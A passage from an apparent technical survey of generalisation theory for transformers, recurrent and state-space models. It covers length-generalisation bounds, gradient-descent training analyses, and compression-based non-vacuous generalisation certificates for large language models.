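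Even a short equation can require a very long string. The smallest solution of x² = 61y² + 1 with y > 0 has x = 1,766,319,049. In the proof's encoding, the string contains x², or about 3 × 10^18, copies of one letter.

There are only finitely many programs of each size, so a sufficient training length always exists, but it grows faster than any computable function of the size. This result applies to transformers that round numbers to a fixed precision except inside attention, where the precision grows with the logarithm of the length. It doesn't contradict the result of Izzo and colleagues, because their two-layer transformers have limited weights and respond smoothly to changes in token proportions, whereas a C-RASP program's output can change with one extra letter among a billion.

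If attention also has fixed precision, a head can count only up to a fixed threshold. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the length complexity is then at most exponential in the size of the program or transformer, and that some targets require exponential length. For example, a model with p bits of precision can check whether a string contains at least 2^p a's, and shorter strings can't distinguish it from a model that rejects everything.

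The number of strings up to an exponential length is doubly exponential. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, prove that strings with short descriptions, such as "a repeated a million times", are enough. This reduces the sample size to a single exponential.

Their result may explain why transformers that check whether a string has an even number of a's don't generalise to longer strings, even when no string has more than k = 50 a's. This failure is puzzling because a C-RASP program exists for the task. The new upper bound on the number of training samples needed is exponential in k for this task but polynomial in k for checking whether a string has more than k a's. In experiments, Zetzsche and colleagues found much better generalisation on the second task. However, an upper bound can't prove that the first task is hard.

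### More strings or longer strings

All these theorems assume either unlimited data or a complete set of short strings. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) bounds the error for n random training strings of length up to T. The bound applies to transformers with any number of layers, fixed precision, softmax attention and no positional encodings.

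The proof tracks the joint state of the target and the learned transformer as they read a string. Because precision is fixed, there are finitely many joint states, and the pair never returns to one it has left, so the number of state changes has some bound C. If the two transformers agree on all strings of up to C letters, they agree on all strings.

For uniformly random strings over K letters, each new letter changes the state with probability at least 1/K until it reaches a final state. Let a(T) be the probability of at least C successes in T independent trials with success probability 1/K. Then at any length M ≥ T, the error rate is at most

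K/(K − 1) · Q/(n · a(T)).

For the ERM, Q is essentially the logarithm of the number of weight settings plus ln(1/δ), as in the finite-precision baseline for a class with a perfect predictor. The new factor a(T) is a lower bound on the share of training strings that are long enough to reveal everything relevant.

The table shows the data needed for K = 2 and C = 10. The unit n₀ is the number of strings that would be enough if a(T) were 1.

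| Length T | a(T) | Strings | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,024 n₀ | 10,240 n₀ |
| 15 | 0.151 | 6.6 n₀ | 99 n₀ |
| 20 | 0.588 | 1.7 n₀ | 34 n₀ |
| 25 | 0.885 | 1.1 n₀ | 28 n₀ |
| 50 | 1.000 | n₀ | 50 n₀ |
| 100 | 1.000 | n₀ | 100 n₀ |

There is no guarantee for strings shorter than 10 tokens. Doubling the length from 10 to 20 reduces the total number of tokens needed 300-fold, but beyond about 25, longer strings waste tokens. In general, with a fixed token budget, lengthening the strings helps more than adding strings until the length T is somewhat above KC, after which adding strings helps more. Henry and colleagues also construct targets and input distributions for which the error is of order 1/(n · a(T)), so the tradeoff is not just an artifact of the proof.

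This is hard to apply because C is unknown for a real task. The general bounds on C are very large, and Henry and colleagues prove that any such bound must grow at least in proportion to the number of values a stored number can take, which is about 65,000 for 16-bit numbers. Attention to a local window of W tokens, which supplies some information about position, makes the guarantee much weaker. With R = WL + 1, it multiplies C by R and lowers the probability of a state change from 1/K to K^(−R). For two letters (K = 2), two layers (L = 2) and W = 4, the probability falls from 1/2 to 1/512.

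Individual tasks can be much easier. Henry and colleagues trained ordinary 32-bit transformers on three families of tasks and tested them at five times the training length. In one task, the transformer has to detect whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared. A uniformly random string of 15 letters contains all of them about three times in a million, but a string of 50 letters does so about 60% of the time. Training on longer strings greatly reduced the number of strings needed. The researchers kept only runs with perfect training accuracy, so the results don't show how often training succeeds.

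The size of the trained model had little effect in these experiments, while more complex targets needed more and longer strings. But the ERM bound grows with the square of the trained model's width, so Henry and colleagues also analyse a learner that draws random weights until they fit the data. This learner favours functions that many weight settings produce, which tend to be simple. If the target needs a width of 10 and the model has a width of 1,000, the main term in the bound falls from 1,000² to 1,000 × 10.

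### Is a stable state enough?

In the contracting recurrent networks of the stability bounds, where U has spectral norm at most a < 1, the tokens before the last T change the output by at most B_V B_W a^T/(1 − a). Two such networks that agree on all sequences of T tokens therefore differ by at most twice this amount on longer ones. For a = 0.9 and B_V = B_W = 1, this bound on the difference is 0.0005 if T = 100, but 7 if T = 10. The guarantee applies only to targets that also depend little on earlier tokens, so it doesn't help with tasks that need a longer memory than the training sequences.

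For state-space models, the weaker condition that all eigenvalues of A lie below 1 in absolute value does not guarantee low error on sequences longer than those in training. For example, a state that stores the last T + 1 tokens in a queue can output the token from T steps ago. All eigenvalues of its matrix are zero, yet the model outputs zero on every sequence of up to T tokens and then starts to repeat the input. If the training sequences have at most T tokens, this model and one that always outputs zero give the same outputs in training, so both can reach zero training loss.

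The training algorithm can rule out such solutions. *Learning Low Dimensional State Spaces with Overparameterized Recurrent Neural Nets* (Cohen-Karlik, Menuhin-Gruman and colleagues, 2022) studies linear recurrent networks with a symmetric matrix A and unlimited data. If gradient descent with very small steps starts from weights with B equal to the transpose of C and reaches zero loss, the network is correct at every length. This result requires that the target have the same symmetry and that the training length be more than twice the target's state size. The earlier *On the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Temporal Extrapolation* (Cohen-Karlik, Ben David and colleagues, 2022) covers only targets without memory.

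Because of the symmetry, the weight on a token from j steps ago is a sum Σ p_i a_i^j, where the a_i are eigenvalues and the p_i are not negative. Suppose the target's weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and the network matches the first three. The p_i then add up to 1, so we can treat them as probabilities. The eigenvalues have mean 0.9 and mean square 0.81, so their variance is zero. All the probability must therefore be on 0.9, so the network matches the target at every later step.

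Length generalization does not require a fading state. *Provable Length Generalization in Sequence Prediction via Spectral Filtering* (2024) covers noiseless linear systems whose memory may never fade. A learner that updates its predictor as it reads T tokens needs a context of only about T^(1/3) tokens, or 100 for T = 1,000,000. With that context, its total excess loss over the best full-context predictor of the same kind is at most of order √T.

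The experiments in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* suggest that trained state-space models fail on long sequences because the hidden state takes values that never occurred in training. In a Mamba-2 model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, the standard deviation of the state almost doubled by position 8,192.

Starting some training sequences from the final state of another sequence fixed the failure even though it made the states larger at almost all positions, so large states are not a problem in themselves. About 500 extra steps of this training, 0.1% of the original training, extended good performance from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. The main test was whether perplexity stays low at later positions. A model could also pass this test by ignoring distant tokens, but performance improved on tasks that require retrieving distant information too.

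Such training can't remove the memory limit of a fixed-size state. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) proves that state-space models cannot accurately solve tasks whose outputs become truly long, in a sense the paper defines. But the models can learn any tractable task and generalise to any length if they have interactive access to suitable external tools and the right training data.

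## What is proved about models that were actually trained

Most of the upper bounds so far assume that training finds the ERM, or a predictor that fits the data about as well. One way to drop this assumption is to analyse gradient descent itself, which researchers have done only for small or extremely wide models on simple data. The other way is to compute a bound for a trained model from its training loss and compressed size, which works even for models with billions of weights.

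### A wide recurrent network near its random start

In *Can SGD Learn Recurrent Neural Networks with Provable Generalization?*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2019) study the basic recurrent network with ReLU in place of tanh. They train only the recurrent matrix U, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each randomly drawn training sequence. The matrices W and V keep their random starting values.

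The entries of U are initially Gaussian with variance 2/w, where w is the number of hidden units. Each entry of Uh then has mean square 2‖h‖²/w, and ReLU removes about half, so a typical hidden state keeps its length from one step to the next. But the spectral norm of U is about 2.8, so stability bounds based on that norm would grow exponentially with T.

In a very wide network, tiny changes to the individual weights are enough to fit the data. For such small changes, the output is almost linear in the change to U, so the loss, which is convex in the output, is almost convex in that change. Allen-Zhu and Li construct a change to U that makes the network approximate a given target, and prove that SGD does nearly as well.

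The targets have the form

F_j = Σ_{i<j} Σ_r φ_ijr(⟨u_ijr, x_i⟩), with r running from 1 to p.

Each φ is a smooth function of one earlier token and may differ for every pair of positions. The risk, averaged over the SGD steps and summed over positions, is guaranteed to be within ε of the lowest risk in this target class. If the φ are polynomials of fixed degree, the required n is p²/ε² times a polynomial in T, d and ln w. For functions such as tanh, the power of T also grows with ln(1/ε).

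The polynomial is large because one of its factors is the square of a complexity measure. For φ(z) = z, this measure is at least 10⁴√T if an unspecified constant has the value the paper suggests, so for T = 100 its square is at least 10¹⁰. For the same T and d = 10, linear regression on all Td numbers needs on the order of 1,000 sequences.

None of these targets combines two tokens. If the tokens are random signs and the output is x₃·x₇, every function of a single token is uncorrelated with the output. With squared loss, the best function in the class does no better than always predicting zero. The lookup tasks are also outside the class, because one token determines which other token matters.

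### What the gate of a simplified Mamba learns

Shandirasegaran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics*, analyse a single selective layer followed by a small ReLU network. The state update is

H_t = (1 − g_t) H_{t−1} + g_t b_t x_tᵀ, with g_t = σ(⟨v, x_t⟩),

where σ is the standard sigmoid and b_t is a linear function of x_t. Gradient descent trains the gate vector v and the hidden layer of the ReLU network, while all other weights keep their initial values. The model has one head and no normalisation or skip connections.

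Each token is a noisy copy of one of d orthogonal patterns, and only two of them, o₊ and o₋, affect the label. In the first version of the task, the more frequent of the two determines the label. Training then increases the inner products of v with both o₊ and o₋, while its inner products with the other patterns stay close to zero. The layer therefore writes relevant tokens into its state more strongly than irrelevant ones.

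Let α_r be the average share of tokens that support the label and α_c the share that contradict it. The theorem requires the number of training sequences n to be of order T²d/(η²(α_r − α_c)²) and the number of training steps to be of order T²/(η(α_r − α_c)²), where η is the learning rate. For T = 100, d = 20, and shares of 0.3 and 0.1, n is about 5 million with η = 1 and 500 million with η = 0.1, ignoring constants. There is no obvious reason why smaller steps should need more data, or why n should grow with T when the shares stay the same, so both dependences are probably artifacts of the proof.

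In the second version, every sequence contains two copies of each relevant pattern. The two o₊ tokens are close together if the label is positive, and the two o₋ tokens are close together if it is negative. Training barely changes the inner products of v with the relevant patterns, but makes those with the irrelevant patterns strongly negative. The gate then almost closes for irrelevant tokens, so they no longer erase the state.

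At the start of training v is zero, so g_t is 1/2 and each new token halves the old state. This is why distance matters so much in the bound, which is of order

T²d/(η²(2^(−s) − 2^(−s′))²),

where s and s′ are the distances between the o₊ tokens in positive and negative sequences. Increasing s from 1 to 10 and s′ from 10 to 30 multiplies the required n by about 260,000. The number of training steps grows with the inverse of the same difference, without the square.

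Both theorems state that the final risk is exactly zero. This can't be literally true under the data model's Gaussian noise, because any sequence can occur with either label. The claim could hold if the noise were bounded. Shandirasegaran and colleagues note that earlier work on transformers gives no guarantee for the second task, but the lack of a guarantee does not show that transformers need more data for it.

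### Learning a chain of thought by gradient descent

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, study problems such as

x₁ = x₀ + 2, x₂ = x₁ + 5, x₀ = 3,

with arithmetic modulo 6. The model writes down the values one at a time, first x₁ = 5 and then x₂ = 4. At each step it has to find the latest value and the rule that uses it, then apply the rule.

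A one-layer transformer without position codes learns these two skills in separate stages. In the first, attention stays uniform and the feedforward part learns the arithmetic from one-step problems, in which every clause is relevant. In the second, the feedforward part stays fixed and attention learns from two-step problems to find the relevant clauses. The number of training steps is polynomial in the vocabulary size K.

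After this training, the model also solves chains of up to order K^c steps, for some constant c between 0 and 1, with a per-step error that falls like a power of 1/K. In the two-step problems, all irrelevant clauses together receive at most order K^(−c) of the attention, so many more can be present before they outweigh the relevant ones. Huang and colleagues measure accuracy at each step given correct earlier values, as in teacher forcing, so errors can add up over a whole chain.

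The chain lengths covered by the guarantee depend on the rules. In arithmetic modulo 6, only one rule turns a given value into another given value, but when the rules are all 120 permutations of five values, 24 do. With these permutations, attention concentrates less sharply, and the guarantee covers only chains up to a constant factor longer than those in training. If the model repeatedly trains on its own solutions and the chain length doubles each round, on the order of log K rounds are enough to reach length K.

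The theorem doesn't bound the number of training examples needed, because it assumes gradient descent on the exact expected loss. With a finite training set, the earlier sample bounds for whole chains would apply to any run that fits every chain, but nobody has proved that gradient descent would reach such a fit here. The proof also assumes that K goes to infinity, that the model's output scores are capped, and that training changes only two of the 25 blocks of the attention matrix.

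### From compressed size to a guarantee

The finite-class argument splits the failure probability δ equally among all predictors, whereas a compression bound gives larger shares to predictors with shorter descriptions.

Before seeing the data, fix a code that represents models as strings of bits, such that no string is the beginning of another. If C(h) is the number of bits for model h, the numbers 2^(−C(h)) add up to at most 1, by Kraft's inequality. We can therefore give model h the share δ · 2^(−C(h)). For a loss whose values span a range Δ, Hoeffding's inequality then shows, as in the finite-class argument, that with probability at least 1 − δ every model satisfies

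R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √((C(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

If each of the P weights is stored in b bits, C(h) is bP and the gap is the same as in the baseline, apart from a small term. The bound is tighter if the trained model can be compressed further. It also holds for any training method, even one that stops far from the minimum.

Unlike most earlier results, this result bounds the risk itself rather than the excess over the best model in the class. In next-token prediction, it also gives a loose bound on the excess over the best possible predictor. The bound is loose because the risk includes the entropy of the text.

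### Documents as samples

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) therefore mix the model's predictions with a uniform distribution with weight α, so that every token has a probability of at least α/K. For a vocabulary of K = 50,257 tokens and α = 0.1, the range Δ of the loss is about 18.8 bits per token.

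These guarantees treat each document as one independent sample, which makes the sample size n small compared with the size of the model. With ten million documents, for example, a gap of 1.5 bits requires a compressed model size of at most about 184,000 bits, or 23 kilobytes, whereas the smallest GPT-2 model has 124 million weights.

Lotfi and colleagues achieve this much compression by restricting the model's weights from the start of training. The weights are a random starting point plus a low-rank change, and a short trained vector determines that change through a fixed random projection. A seed reproduces the random parts, so only the short vector needs to be stored.

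The resulting bound for a network of this size is 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing uniformly. This was the first non-vacuous bound for a language model, meaning one below the loss of uniform guessing. Similar bounds hold for models with up to 849 million weights. But the compressed model often writes ungrammatical text, and its loss on held-out text is 10.53 bits, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary model. The bound for the ordinary model is vacuous, at 70.76 bits. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that a bound for a compressed model may not hold for the original.

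### Tokens as samples

There are far more tokens than documents, but tokens are not independent. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) handles this dependence with a martingale, a running sum whose next change has mean zero whatever happened before.

At each position in a text of m tokens, a fixed model has an actual loss on the token that appears and an expected loss on a token drawn from the text's true distribution after the same context. The difference between these losses has mean zero given everything before that position. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to sums of such differences, so the compression bound holds with m in place of n and without assuming independence.

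The bounded quantity is

(1/m) Σ_i E[loss on a new token X_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}].

The average pairs contexts from the training text with new next tokens, so it does not directly measure the model's loss after a context from another document.

If the context always determined the next token, the quantity would equal the training loss for every model, even one that had memorised the text and failed on any other. Real text is less predictable, so the quantity can exceed the training loss when a model memorises. For example, if two continuations are equally likely and a model gives the one in the training text a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, its training loss there is 0.01 bits, but its expected loss on a new token is 3.3 bits.

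With the same compression method as before, switching from documents to tokens lowers the bound for the small GPT-2 architecture from 12.12 to 10.49 bits. More importantly, the switch makes such extreme compression unnecessary. Storing an ordinary trained GPT-2 at reduced precision gives a bound of 7.61 bits.

For LLaMA2 models with two bits per weight, on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, the bound on the loss is 4.28 bits per token with 7 billion weights and 6.39 with 70 billion. Uniform guessing has a loss of 14.97. The larger model has the weaker guarantee despite its lower training loss, because the gap between the training loss and the bound grows with the square root of the compressed size. With Δ = 18, the formula gives a gap of about 1.1 bits for the smaller model and 3.6 for the larger.

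Lotfi and colleagues do not know which data LLaMA2 was trained on, but their bound holds whether or not the dataset was included. If it was not, the code length is unnecessary, and the gap for the full dataset would be only about 0.00002 bits. A test on new data therefore measures risk much better. The bound is meant to explain how much of a model's performance follows from its training loss and compressed size.

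Lotfi and colleagues also compute the bound for models that see only the last few tokens. A quantised GPT-2 has a bound of 9.0 bits with two tokens of context, 7.9 with four and 7.6 with 1,024. The best bound for a Markov chain, which stores the frequencies of short token sequences, is 10.5. This gap shows that GPT-2 learns more than these frequencies, but extending its context from four tokens to 1,024 lowers the bound by only 0.3 bits.

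### A sharper inequality and shorter codes

Azuma's inequality uses only the range of the loss. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, also use its variation, as in the proofs of fast rates. Let c be the code length per token in natural units, C ln 2/m plus a negligible term. The gap is then at most

c ln K + Σ√c + √(2c) + quantisation error,

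in nats, where one nat is 1.44 bits. Here Σ measures how much the loss varies around the value that the model itself expects. The last two terms before the quantisation error still contain √c, but their factors are much smaller than the full range Δ.

Finzi and colleagues study models with about 20 training tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. With K = 50,000 and three bits per weight, they estimate a gap of about 1.8 nats, whereas Azuma's inequality would give about 3. On the Pythia family of models, Σ and the quantisation error fall as models grow. The other two terms are larger and stay constant as long as the number of bits per weight does.

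The new inequality should also improve the older certificates. For LLaMA2 with 7 billion weights, c is about 0.008. If Σ is 0.3, about the level Pythia approaches, the gap would fall from 1.1 bits to about 0.35.

To make c itself shrink, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, compress the training process instead of the weights. A student model learns from text that it generates itself, and a teacher model that trains on real data chooses which samples the student uses:

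1. The student generates numbered candidate batches with a random number generator whose seed is known.
2. The teacher accepts one of them, by a rule that makes the accepted batch a random draw from the teacher's own distribution.
3. The code stores the number of the accepted batch, and the student trains on it.

Anyone with the seed and the list of numbers can repeat the training without the teacher and get exactly the same student. Each number takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's distributions over batches. If these distributions are close, each number takes only a few bits, however many weights the models have.

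Finding the accepted batches can take exponentially many attempts, so Qiu and colleagues calculate the code's length without producing the code. This is enough because the bound only requires that a code of that length exists. The length is close to one bit per weight for models with 20 training tokens per weight. With K = 50,000, the terms c ln K and √(2c) then add up to about 0.64 nats, compared with 2.0 at four bits per weight.

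These are the tightest bounds so far for such models, with up to about a billion weights. They are tighter even than the bounds that four-bit compression would give if it lost no accuracy. The certified gap for a character-level model with 247 million weights is 0.26 nats. The code length per weight falls as models grow, so the gap would vanish if the trend continued. When Qiu and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then worsened, as one would expect from memorisation.

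The certificate applies to the student, not the teacher, and it still bounds only the loss averaged over the training contexts.

| Model | Unit | Certified loss, bits per unit | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 architecture, 124 million weights, extreme compression | document | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, quantised | token | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights, quantised | token | 4.28 | 14.97 |
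| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights, quantised | token | 6.39 | 14.97 |
| Student of Qiu and colleagues, 247 million weights | character | 2.0 | 6.6 |

The unit is what the proof counts as one sample. In the first row, the loss is still an average per token. The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because a character contains less information than a token.

### Certificates for new prompts

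Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model by rewarding answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The prompts can be independent samples, so a certificate can cover new prompts instead of contexts already seen. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives the first such certificates for models with billions of weights.

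The model's answers are random, which complicates the proof. Zhu and colleagues use the fact that one can sample a token by adding independent noise to each score and picking the token with the highest total. They treat the noise as a second input, which makes the answer a fixed function of the prompt and the noise, so the compression argument applies.

Only the fine-tuning needs a code, since the base model is fixed beforehand. With 10,000 prompts and many sampled answers for each, a gap of 0.1 in accuracy allows a code of only about 270 bits, or 17 numbers of 16 bits each. Zhu and colleagues first train a model without this restriction, then train a second model to imitate it with very few adjustable numbers. The second model keeps 84–97% of the first one's performance. The guaranteed accuracy is within 6–11% of the measured accuracy and exceeds the base model's by 9–51%.

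The proof applies only if the base model did not learn from the same prompts, because otherwise the code would depend on the data.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) extends this line of work to language models that grade other models' answers.

### Recurrent and state-space language models

There seems to be no published certificate of this kind for a recurrent or state-space language model. The theory allows one, because the proofs do not use attention. They require only the training loss, the loss variation and a valid code, and the formula does not include the context length.

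For example, a state-space model with 3 billion four-bit weights, trained on 300 billion tokens, has c = 0.028. With K = 50,000 and Σ = 0.3, Finzi and colleagues' bound gives a gap of about 0.6 nats plus the quantisation error. A transformer of the same size would have the same gap, so their certificates could differ only because of how well each model fits the text, how much its loss varies and how far it compresses. Requential coding should also work for recurrent models, since it requires only that the student can generate text and learn from it.
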